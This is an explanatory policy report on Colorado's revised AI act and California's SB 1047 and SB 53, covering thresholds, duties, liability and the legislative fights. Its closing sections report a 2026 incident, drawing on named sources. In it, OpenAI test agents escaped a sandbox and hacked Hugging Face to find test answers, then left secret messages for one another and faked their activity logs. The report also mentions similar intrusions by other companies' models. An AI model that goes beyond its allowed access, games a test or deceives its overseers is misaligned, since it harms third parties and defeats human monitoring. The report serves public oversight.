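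Some of the changes answer complaints from 2024. Developers must give customers documentation only for uses the developers marketed, configured or contracted for, which largely settles the question Cerkovnik's company faced about general-purpose models. The act also excludes chatbots not intended for consequential decisions, provided the company's usage policy forbids using their output for such decisions. The policy no longer has to address discriminatory content, a requirement that had been the easiest part of the law for xAI to challenge.

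Hospitals and other health care organisations gained a broad exemption, except when they hire or decide who gets financial help with a bill. The new act has no equivalent of the banks' 2024 exemption, but it lets lenders use the rejection notices they already send under federal law if those notices also contain what Colorado requires. Small deployers also lost their exemption, though the new act dropped most of the paperwork that they had been exempt from.

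The act also addresses liability, the issue that had ended the August 2025 deal. It confirms that a person can sue a developer as well as a deployer under Colorado's existing discrimination laws, and it requires courts to divide the fault between them. A developer is liable only if the customer used the product as the developer had intended or marketed it. The act creates no new joint and several liability, which was a win for technology companies. But it voids contract clauses that make one company pay for the other's discrimination, so a software maker can no longer shift the whole risk to a landlord. Holland & Knight (2026) told clients that this change required an immediate review of their contracts with AI vendors.

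The state expects enforcement to be cheap. The legislature gave Weiser's department $46,190 for the first budget year, enough for two-fifths of one employee.

### A refinement or a retreat?

*As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), by Engine, which lobbies for start-ups, describes a widespread retreat from broad AI laws, led by Colorado. Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act* (2026) likewise calls the new act "decidedly narrower". Rodriguez's complaint that technology companies' money had doomed the original law is consistent with such a retreat.

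*Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (PYMNTS, 2026) makes the opposite case, summarising an analysis by the law firm Mintz. Mintz argues that the new act covers more technology because it is no longer limited to high-risk AI, and that its "materially influence" test is broader than the old "substantial factor" test. The first point has some merit, since the act now covers even a simple scoring formula if it uses personal data. The second is doubtful, because the new act requires that the output does alter the outcome, while the 2024 law required only that it could. Mintz also says the act makes companies assess potential harms, but the act contains no such duty.

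A better argument for refinement is that the sponsors could have given up more. The 2026 act keeps the advance notice and the appeal, which Rodriguez, Polis and Weiser had offered to drop in their June 2024 letter. Someone rejected by a program will still find out about it and can ask a human to review the decision. These protections were half of what the sponsors originally wanted.

The other, newer half of the 2024 law was meant to make companies look for discrimination before it hurt anyone, and that half is gone. The change is therefore a large retreat, though not a total defeat. An applicant can correct an error in her own file, but she can't see whether a program rejects people like her more often than others. Only the company or its software supplier could easily find that out, and Colorado no longer requires either to check.

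### The attorney general's rules

The act required Weiser to adopt rules by 1 January 2027 on what rejected applicants must be told and how they can use their rights. His office published a first draft on 11 August 2026. According to Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*, the office asked the public to help choose between two tests for when the law applies to an AI tool, a choice that would decide whether it covered some of the most common recruiting tools.

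A revised draft followed on 6 October, and the department held a public hearing on 26 October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) welcomed the choice of test and several other changes but objected to much of the rest.

The most important objection is to the October draft's presumption that a program materially influenced a decision if its output was about the person, the decision-maker saw it, and it matched the result. If a manager rejects an applicant after reading her references and seeing the program's recommendation to reject her, the presumption applies even if the manager would have done the same without the program. Crenshaw is right, strictly speaking, that this "conflates correlation with causation", but a company can rebut the presumption by showing, for instance,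 that the manager independently reviewed substantial information. The company has that evidence and the applicant doesn't, so it makes sense to ask the company for it. Without a rule like this, a manager who approves every recommendation could claim to have independently agreed with the program each time.

The Chamber also wants companies to disclose only categories of data sources, such as "public records". The draft requires names, including those of data brokers and courts. Large companies with many suppliers may struggle to trace every source, especially since the draft presumes they know where their vendors' data came from. But if an applicant has someone else's eviction on her record, the name matters most, because it tells her where to get the mistake fixed. The act itself requires "types, categories, and sources", and the department can reasonably read "sources" to mean more than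 categories.

The Chamber's case is weaker on human review. Crenshaw writes that the act requires only a trained reviewer with authority to override the decision, and that the draft rules go further. But the act also requires the reviewer to consider the evidence, avoid defaulting to the program's output and have enough information to understand that output.

The complaint about timing is fairer. Companies will get the final rules shortly before they have to follow them, and the Chamber asked for at least twelve months or a phased start. The department said only that it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt. As Crenshaw points out, this does not bind later decisions, and Weiser's last term ends in January. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reported that technology, banking and other business groups made similar requests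 at the hearing.

Consumer advocates complained that the draft rules were too weak. Kara Williams of EPIC, a privacy group, testified that many of the rules would let deployers keep avoiding responsibility for the harm they cause.

### Where things stood in December 2026

By early December there was no public sign of final rules. The act's duties begin on 1 January whether or not Weiser finishes the rules, although Davis Polk wrote that the start date depended on his finishing them in time. Late rules would leave companies to interpret the duties on their own. On 20 November, Zweifel-Keegan (2026) still told privacy professionals in *A view from DC* to expect the January start.

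The lawsuit also remained unresolved. Gibson (2026), in *xAI v. Weiser*, listed it as ongoing on 1 June, and no ruling on any of the constitutional claims has been reported. xAI's 28 days ran out on 11 June if the new act started them, but they have not begun if the company can wait for the final rules.

xAI would in any case need a different complaint to attack the new act. The duty to prevent discrimination, which both xAI and the Justice Department had made their main target, disappears on 1 January. The company could still argue that the required notices compel speech or that "materially influence" is too vague. Those are narrower claims, and courts have long allowed states to require factual disclosures from businesses.

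## California's vetoed bill on AI catastrophes, SB 1047

Wiener introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024, two months before Rodriguez introduced his bill in Colorado. Wiener's bill addressed a different danger, that someone might use a very capable AI model to build a biological weapon or shut down a power grid, or that a model might do comparable damage on its own. The largest AI companies had already promised the White House they would test for such risks, and Wiener wanted to make the promise enforceable.

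### Which models and harms the bill covered

The final text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), applied to "covered models". Until 2027, this meant models that took both more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train. The bill required developers to calculate the cost from average market prices for cloud computing, so a company with its own chips could not avoid coverage by reporting a lower figure.

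A company could also become responsible for someone else's covered model by fine-tuning it (training it further on new data) if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million.

The bill was meant to prevent "critical harm", which covered:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, if the model carried them out or gave precise instructions
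- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a model that acted with little human oversight, in a way that would be a serious crime for a person
- other harms of similar severity.

The model had to cause the harm or "materially enable" it. Information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not count. Nathan Calvin worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of three advocacy groups that sponsored the bill. His *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* explains that a model would count, for example, if it combined obscure virology papers into a usable plan for a weapon.

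### The threshold in chip-hours and dollars

Suppose a developer rents H100s, the Nvidia chips that many AI companies were using in 2024. Each can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, a common number format for training. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume they achieve 40% of that speed. The threshold then works out as:

10²⁶ ÷ (10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours

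A cluster of 25,000 chips would take nearly four months to finish the run. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, the run would cost $139 million and meet the cost test too. But the answer is sensitive to the assumptions, especially whether the developer uses 8-bit arithmetic, which is about twice as fast on these chips.

| Arithmetic | Share of top speed | Price per chip-hour | Chip-hours | Cost of 10²⁶ operations | Over $100 million? |
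|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 40% | $2.00 | 69 million | $139 million | Yes |
| 16-bit | 30% | $2.00 | 93 million | $185 million | Yes |
| 16-bit | 40% | $1.25 | 69 million | $87 million | No |
| 8-bit | 40% | $2.00 | 35 million | $69 million | No |
| 8-bit | 40% | $3.00 | 35 million | $104 million | Yes |

Estimates from the time are in the same range. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) put the cost of 10²⁶ operations at about $100 million. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had estimated $70 million, or $110 million on older chips, according to Mowshowitz's *SB 1047 Is Weakened* (2024). In July, the law firm Orrick (2024) noted that no publicly disclosed model had yet passed the compute threshold.

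As computing got cheaper, a developer could have used well over 10²⁶ operations to train a model while spending less than $100 million, and the bill would not have applied. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the compute threshold, but only the legislature could have changed the $100 million threshold, apart from adjustments for inflation.

### What developers had to do

The bill required a developer, before training a covered model, to protect it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to explain how the developer would test for critical harm and handle later modifications to the model, and when it would order a shutdown. The developer chose the tests and safeguards itself, but had to publish the protocol, with redactions for trade secrets and public safety, and give the attorney general the full version on request.

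Once the model was ready, the developer had to assess whether it could cause critical harm, keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and add appropriate safeguards. It could not release a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, or use one internally for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance.

The shutdown requirement covered training, the model and any modified copies, but only those the developer controlled. The bill required the developer to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure before carrying it out. It also required cloud companies to check the identity of customers who rented enough computing power to train a covered model, and to be able to cut them off.

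From 2026, the bill would also have required each developer to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report. A senior executive would have had to sign an annual statement of compliance. The company would have had 72 hours to tell the attorney general about a safety incident, such as the theft of a model.

The whistleblower protections were broader than the rest of the bill. Under the bill, developers of covered models could not stop employees from warning the state about an unreasonable risk of critical harm, or punish them for it, even if the company had broken no law and the model was too small to be covered. Contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on these risks had the same protection. Companies also had to offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who used it.

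### Liability

As in Colorado's 2024 law, the main standard was reasonable care, and only the attorney general could sue a developer for breaching its safety duties. A court would consider the quality of the developer's protocol, whether the developer had followed it, and how it compared with similar developers' protocols.

The civil penalties applied only if a violation had caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The bill capped them at 10% of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For the $139 million model above, that is about $14 million and $42 million, which is small next to a $500 million catastrophe. A company could owe more in damages, including punitive damages, which the bill did not cap. The attorney general could also ask a court to order a company to comply before anyone had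 suffered harm.

### How the bill changed

In spring 2024, the bill still covered any model likely to perform as well as one trained with 10²⁶ operations in 2024, even if a more efficient training method let its developer use fewer operations. According to MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*, critics feared that the performance test would eventually cover smaller developers. In June, Wiener dropped that test and added the $100 million training-cost test. Mowshowitz objected that the bill would now weaken over time instead of growing stronger.

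Later that month, an Assembly committee removed the bill's "limited duty exemption", which would have let developers skip most duties for a model if they could rule out dangerous capabilities. The amended bill applied in full to any model that was large enough, even a harmless one.

On 23 July, Anthropic (2024) told the legislature that it would support the bill only with substantial changes. It wanted the state to let companies write their own safety protocols and to hold them liable if a weak protocol led to a catastrophe. It argued that AI safety was too new for the state to enforce standards in advance, and that it had found many ambiguities in its own safety policy when it first applied the policy to a product.

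This approach would have let companies experiment, but it relied on the threat of a lawsuit after people had died. A company that doesn't believe in the risk has little reason to prepare for it, and may be unable to pay for the damage afterwards. Wiener accepted about half of what Anthropic wanted, mostly in amendments that an Assembly committee approved on 15 August.

| Anthropic's request | Final bill |
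|---|---|
| Penalise developers before harm only for missing or false protocols, or imminent danger | Mostly accepted, though the attorney general could still seek court orders |
| Count the quality of the protocol when judging reasonable care | Accepted |
| Abolish the planned Frontier Model Division, a new regulator | Accepted, but an existing agency took over some powers and a supervisory board stayed |
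| Remove the penalty of perjury for false certifications | Accepted |
| Drop rules on uniform prices for computing and AI models | Accepted |
| Drop identity checks on cloud customers | Rejected |
| Allow 15 days to report an incident | Rejected; 72 hours stayed |
| Limit whistleblower protection to false statements and breaches of the protocol | Rejected |
| Remove "other" harms from the definition of critical harm | Rejected |

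The August amendments also replaced "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe with "reasonable care", a more familiar and less demanding standard. In return, companies would have had to publish their protocols and audit reports instead of only sending them to the state.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote to Newsom on 21 August that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", though he was not certain (Anthropic, 2024). He thought the remaining burdens would be manageable if the state was careful. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 a year later, it wrote that "prescriptive technical mandates" had plagued SB 1047.

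### Supporters and opponents

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited AI researchers, supported the bill. Hinton wanted "legislation with real teeth", according to *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, published by Scott Wiener's office. Other leading researchers disagreed, including Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who argued in *Fortune* that August that the bill would harm academic and open-source work.

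OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, opposed the bill. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had signed a public warning about the existential risk from AI, as had Hinton and Amodei. In its letter to Wiener, OpenAI (2024) argued that federal agencies should handle the national security questions raised by frontier models because they have the expertise. It also warned that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California.

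Wiener replied that OpenAI's letter "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", as quoted in Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). He was nearly right, because OpenAI mainly objected to who would regulate and did not call any of the bill's duties unworkable. Its argument depended on Congress acting. Amodei agreed that federal rules might be best in theory, but doubted they would come in time.

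Google and Meta also criticized the bill. Meta had a particular interest because it released its Llama models for anyone to download and modify. Mark Surman, president of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, feared that a developer who had tested its model properly could be liable if someone else later made it dangerous. He told Roll Call (*Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill*, 2024) that this risk could shut out companies, academics and nonprofits that build on open models.

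Surman had a point, because the bill required developers to take reasonable care over modified copies too, and nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. But the final version made developers liable only if they had failed to take reasonable care and their model had materially enabled the harm. The bill was unclear about cheap modifications. Read literally, its definition of a modified copy left out those fine-tuned for less than $10 million, which was probably a drafting mistake, but the protocol still had to address the risk of fine-tuning.

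Business groups objected more broadly. The California Chamber of Commerce (2024) complained in September of "unrealistic guarantees", although the August amendments had already replaced the wording closest to a guarantee. A coalition letter published by NetChoice (2024), a technology trade group, argued that the state should regulate misuse of AI rather than its development. That approach would work better for fraud than for a biological weapon, because punishing the attacker afterwards does little to help.

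Several California Democrats in Congress also opposed the bill. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote to Wiener on 7 August that it relied on tests and guidance that did not yet exist. She also argued that it neglected demonstrated harms such as discrimination and deepfakes, and that nobody would build a business on a model its developer could switch off (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024).

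Wiener (2024), in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, pointed out that developers did not have to be able to shut down open models that had left their possession. Customers already depend on a company to keep running the models it hosts on its own servers. Wiener also answered that federal draft guidance existed, that other California bills dealt with discrimination and deepfakes, and that companies could not avoid the bill by moving, because it applied to anyone doing business in the state. Lofgren was still right that the science of testing was immature. The bill dealt with this by letting companies choose their tests, which also made it harder to tell whether a test was good enough.

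On 15 August, Lofgren and seven other House Democrats, including Ro Khanna, asked Newsom to veto the bill if it passed. Pelosi soon called the bill "well-intentioned but ill-informed", according to Silicon Republic's *Nancy Pelosi latest to oppose California AI safety bill* (2024). The August amendments did not satisfy Lofgren and Representative Anna Eshoo. They praised the new public reporting but told the Assembly speaker that states should defer to Congress on this subject, although they had often defended California's laws against preemption (Lofgren and Eshoo, 2024). They thought federal controls on the physical materials for weapons would be more effective. Such controls could help against biological and chemical attacks, but not against cyberattacks.

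### The votes and the veto

The Senate first passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 in May. The Assembly passed the amended version by 48 to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate agreed to the changes by 30 to 9 the next day, according to FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). Opposition in the Senate had grown even though the amendments had weakened the bill. The final Senate vote was large enough to override a veto, but the Assembly vote was six short of the 54 needed, and lawmakers let the veto stand.

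In his veto message of 29 September, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe and that developers should adopt safety protocols. He accepted that a California-only law might be justified. He objected mainly that the bill selected models by cost and computing power rather than by their actual risks. He wrote that small, specialised models might prove as dangerous as large ones, so the bill could give the public a "false sense of security". He also objected that the bill did not take into account whether a system was used in high-risk settings, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, and that it imposed strict standards on "even the most basic functions" of a large system.

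### Was size the wrong trigger?

Newsom was right that size is a crude measure of danger. A small model trained specifically on biological data could be more useful for making a weapon than a much larger chatbot. The earlier performance test, which measured general ability, would not have covered such a model either. It would have covered cheaper general models that matched the large ones of 2024, but Wiener had removed it to reassure smaller developers.

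But there are good reasons to start with the largest models. As one reader argued in reply to Mowshowitz, new dangerous abilities in general-purpose systems will probably appear in them first, which gives governments some time before cheaper models can do the same. The companies that train the largest models can also afford to test them. Newsom wanted to judge each system by its actual risks, but finding those risks requires testing, and testing every model would burden the start-ups that the bill spared. He could also have signed this bill and left specialised models to a later one.

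The complaint that the bill ignored risky settings is weaker. The bill deliberately left out small models that reject tenants or misdiagnose patients, because those are problems for rules on use like Colorado's. Wiener had pointed Lofgren to the separate California bill on automated decisions. A rule based on settings would also miss the danger SB 1047 was about, since someone could seek help with a weapon from the same chatbot that others use for recipes.

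Newsom's point about basic functions was partly fair. The developer of a very large, harmless model would have had to write a protocol and pay for audits, because legislators had removed the exemption for such models. But a company that used a covered model to draft emails, and hadn't developed it, would have had no duties under the bill.

Newsom cannot have been entirely opposed to regulating models by size, because a year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations. SB 53 requires less of developers, though, so covering a harmless model matters less.

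Wiener called the veto "a setback for everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations". In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, published by his office, he mocked Newsom for finding that the bill "doesn't go far enough, yet goes too far". Newsom's two criticisms are compatible, since a threshold can miss dangerous models and also catch harmless ones. Wiener had a better complaint about timing, saying he would have welcomed the governor's input while he could still amend the bill. He said he would work with Newsom's new group of AI experts, whose recommendations later shaped SB 53.

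## California's transparency law for AI developers, SB 53

After vetoing SB 1047 in September 2024, Newsom asked three experts to lead a study of what California should do instead. They were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who had publicly opposed the bill, Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at UC Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. The New Republic's *The States Leading the Way on Regulating AI* points out that Li also leads an AI start-up whose investors include Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that had lobbied against SB 1047. Li's opposition to the bill and her tie to the firm gave Wiener some reason to expect a report he could not use.

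### The experts' report

The Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models released a draft of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in March 2025 and the final version on 17 June. The report endorsed no particular bill. Under its "trust, but verify" approach, companies would design their own safety practices, since they know their models best, but they would have to disclose what they find, and outsiders would have ways to check it. The group compared AI companies with the tobacco industry, which had hidden its own research on smoking and cancer.

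Wiener could use most of the group's recommendations. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis written for legislators, the group wanted companies to report accidents to the state and users to be able to report them too. The group also suggested protecting employees who warn of dangerous conduct even if the conduct breaks no law, and it stressed independent evaluation. On Newsom's complaint about size, the group advised legislators to make sure they could replace training compute as the measure, not just change the threshold, if it stopped being a good guide to risk.

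SB 53 was then a modest bill to protect whistleblowers and plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups. On 9 July, eight days after the US Senate rejected the moratorium on state AI laws, Wiener announced amendments that turned it into a successor to SB 1047. The largest companies would have to publish their safety protocols and risk evaluations, and report serious incidents to the attorney general within 15 days. Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* presents these duties as promises that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already made voluntarily.

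### What the companies wanted changed

Legislators narrowed the bill considerably over the next two months to meet objections. Among other things, they:

- dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030
- raised the revenue at which the full duties apply from $100 million to $500 million
- cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million
- removed contractors from the whistleblower protections
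- made companies' risk assessments of models they use internally confidential
- limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm
- took away the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covers
- barred cities and counties from making their own rules on the subject.

Losing the audits weakened "trust, but verify" the most, because audits were the main way for an outsider to check a company's claims. Removing contractors weakened it further, because companies often hire outside specialists to attack a model to find weaknesses, and these specialists may be the first to see that something is wrong.

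The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, welcomed the changes but still opposed the bill unless legislators amended it further. They wanted 60 days to fix a violation before any fine, more flexible deadlines for incident reports, and no special whistleblower rules for one industry. They also objected to the revenue threshold, because a small company can build a dangerous model. They quoted the working group, which had cautioned against thresholds based on a company's size, citing the Chinese developer DeepSeek as an example.

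That was a good argument, though DeepSeek was an awkward example. It was known for needing little computing power, so its models might have fallen below the compute threshold whatever its revenue. OpenAI, meanwhile, made the opposite complaint, and no bill could have satisfied both. It told Newsom in a public letter that large firms could absorb compliance costs but that "early-stage teams often cannot", as quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*.

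OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 and subpoenaed Nathan Calvin, who had worked on the bill at the advocacy group Encode, for all his documents about it. Anthropic endorsed the bill, alongside unions, the University of California and many AI safety groups. In its letter of support, Anthropic argued that without a law, companies might cut back their safety and disclosure work to compete. A law would hold Anthropic's rivals to practices it already followed, so the company had a commercial interest as well as a safety one.

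The Senate passed an earlier version by 37 votes to 0. It approved the final version by 29 to 8 on 13 September, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), and Newsom signed it on 29 September. He offered it as a model for other states, "especially in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework" (quoted in the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*).

### Which companies the act covers

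As enacted, SB 53 applies to anyone who trains a frontier model, which it defines as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Later training by the same developer counts towards the total. For example, a main training run of 9 × 10²⁵ operations falls just under the threshold. If the developer then uses another 2 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and a scoring system rewards success, the total reaches 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the act applies.

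SB 53 has no training-cost threshold, so it will cover more models as computing gets cheaper, whereas SB 1047 would have covered fewer.

Most of the duties fall on "large" frontier developers, those whose revenue, combined with that of affiliated companies, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Smaller frontier developers must publish a short report when they release a model, report incidents, avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk and respect whistleblowers' rights. But the act sets fines only for large developers.

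The act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading its developer's or user's control, or carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight.

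### The published safety framework

A large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it decides which capabilities are dangerous, tests for them and adds safeguards. It must also describe how it uses outside evaluators, protects unreleased models against theft, responds to incidents, and handles the risks of using a model inside the company, including the risk that the model gets around human oversight.

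The act doesn't set a standard for any of this. A company could write that it rarely uses outside evaluators, and that would count as a description. But it has to follow whatever it publishes, and the attorney general can fine it if it doesn't. This gives companies a reason to promise little, since a vague framework is hard to violate.

SB 53 also lets a company weaken its framework, though the company must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, which may embarrass it. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause development at certain danger points, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

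### Reports on models and incidents

A developer that releases a new frontier model or substantially changes an old one must publish a report giving basic facts such as the model's intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Companies were already publishing long documents about each new model, called "system cards", and a system card can serve as the report if it contains the required information.

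A company that uses a model only internally does not have to publish this report. If it is a large developer, it must instead send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. It must do so every three months unless it sets another reasonable schedule. The summaries are confidential and exempt from public records requests.

Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the same office within 15 days of discovering them. There are four kinds:

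- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) without permission, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, and outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour.

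If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The public can report incidents too. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send the governor and legislature a yearly summary that names no companies.

The New Republic reported that OpenAI had asked Newsom to treat the company as compliant because it had signed the European Union's voluntary code of practice on AI. The act doesn't allow for this, since it lets companies follow only federal rules in place of its own, and only for incident reporting.

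### Whistleblowers and fines

The act forbids developers from punishing or silencing employees who report a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. This protection covers only employees whose job involves assessing or managing critical safety incidents. An engineer who trains models and notices something alarming may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects reports of illegal conduct.

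The protection is strong for the employees it covers. An employee who sues need only show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have done the same without the report. A court can issue temporary orders during the case and can make the company pay a winning employee's legal fees. Large developers must also offer an internal channel for anonymous reports and give employees who use it monthly updates.

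The attorney general can seek a fine of up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that fails to publish a required document, fails to report an incident, misleads the public or breaks its own framework. That is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company large enough to be fined, so the maximum fine for one violation is unlikely to change a decision about a major release, though publicity or evidence that emerges in a lawsuit might.

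### SB 53 and SB 1047 compared

| Subject | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (enacted) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train | Over 10²⁶ operations, at any cost |
| Developers covered | Every developer of a covered model | Every frontier developer, but most duties only above $500 million in revenue |
| Fine-tuning another company's model | Covered from 3 × 10²⁵ operations and over $10 million | Covered only if the company's own training passes the main threshold |
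| Scale of harm | Mass casualties or $500 million of damage | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage |
| Safety plan | Required before training, and published with redactions | Published with redactions; the company must follow it |
| Duty to take reasonable care | Yes | No |
| Ban on releasing a model with unreasonable risk | Yes | No |
| Ability to shut the model down | Required | Not required |
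| Independent audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | Yes | No |
| Report at each release | No | Yes |
| Internal use | Banned, with exceptions such as testing, if the risk is unreasonable | Confidential risk summaries |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk |
| Whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and unpaid advisers | Employees who work on safety risks |
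| Penalties | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30%, but only after harm or an imminent threat | Up to $1 million per violation, with no harm needed |
| Changing the compute threshold | A state agency, from 2027 | Only the legislature, with yearly advice from a state department |
| Public computing cluster | Planned | Planned, if the state funds it |

SB 53 is stricter than SB 1047 in a few ways. It covers models that were cheap to train, requires a report at each release, and allows fines before anyone has suffered harm. But it leaves out the duty to take care, which was central to SB 1047. A company that finds its model is dangerous, reports this honestly and releases the model anyway violates SB 53 only if its own framework ruled out the release. Injured people could still sue under ordinary negligence law.

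### The first eight months

The act took effect on 1 January 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft had already adopted frameworks of this kind, so the immediate change was a legal duty to follow them. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at a hearing in August 2026 that "it's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to Mission Local. The first official figures on incidents and whistleblower reports are due in January 2027, and no fine under the act has become public.

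The hearing followed an accident at OpenAI. The company had been testing how well its models could hack, with the filters that normally block hacking switched off. It ran the models in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only outside connection was a service that fetched software. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service and used it to reach a machine with internet access. They then inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might have the answers to the test, and broke into its systems to look for them.

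The attack involved about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, according to Politico, as quoted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026). Hugging Face detected the attack and shut it down days before OpenAI connected it to its own test. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, later investigated and found that OpenAI's agents, copies of the models working without supervision, had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs. About 1,200 agents had found the message board, and 700 had joined the attack.

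### Why OpenAI did not have to report it

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told the hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. He was plainly right about three of the four kinds of incident. Nobody had died or been injured, and there was no sign of damage near $1 billion.

The fourth kind, deception of the developer, requires no injury. KQED wrote that the act expressly excludes the type of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the exclusion covers only a test designed to elicit the deception, and OpenAI's was designed to elicit hacking. Faked logs and secret messages look like deception that nobody was testing for, so there is a reasonable argument that OpenAI had to report them. That would depend on whether the incident showed "materially increased catastrophic risk", a phrase the act does not explain. Snow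 gave his answer before METR and Redwood published their findings about the logs in late August.

The case would have been simpler under the bill as Wiener presented it in July 2025. His announcement listed loss of control over a model among the incidents that companies would have to report. Legislators then limited this requirement to cases that cause death or injury, one of the changes they made to reduce opposition.

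Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the incident. He is probably right, because that bill required a report of any incident that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, including one in which a model acted in ways no user had requested. Calvin argued that the bill's audits and safety duties could also have helped prevent such accidents. That is less certain, because an auditor might have noticed that OpenAI was not monitoring its test environments closely enough, but could easily have missed a software flaw that OpenAI did not know about.

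Mandatory audits would at least have strengthened outsiders' position. OpenAI let METR and Redwood investigate only events between 26 June and 13 July, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. The two groups also agreed not to examine how effective OpenAI's safeguards were or how well it had responded. Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found three cases in which its models had broken into other organisations' systems. Meta also disclosed unauthorised access. SB 53 did not require reports of those incidents either.

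The act may still apply to OpenAI in another way, because the company's framework must address risks from internal use. If OpenAI failed to follow its own procedures, the attorney general could fine it. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation into the hack.

### Is the act too weak or too burdensome?

Even before the hack, Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that favours AI regulation, warned in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the state had no systematic way to check compliance and would depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The group quoted Newsom as saying that the bill "does a little, not enough". Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, blamed technology industry lobbying for weakening the bill.

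Later events have supported the criticism about verification. California learned about the OpenAI hack from the two companies' public statements, and in August the chair of the responsible committee could not tell whether anyone was obeying the law.

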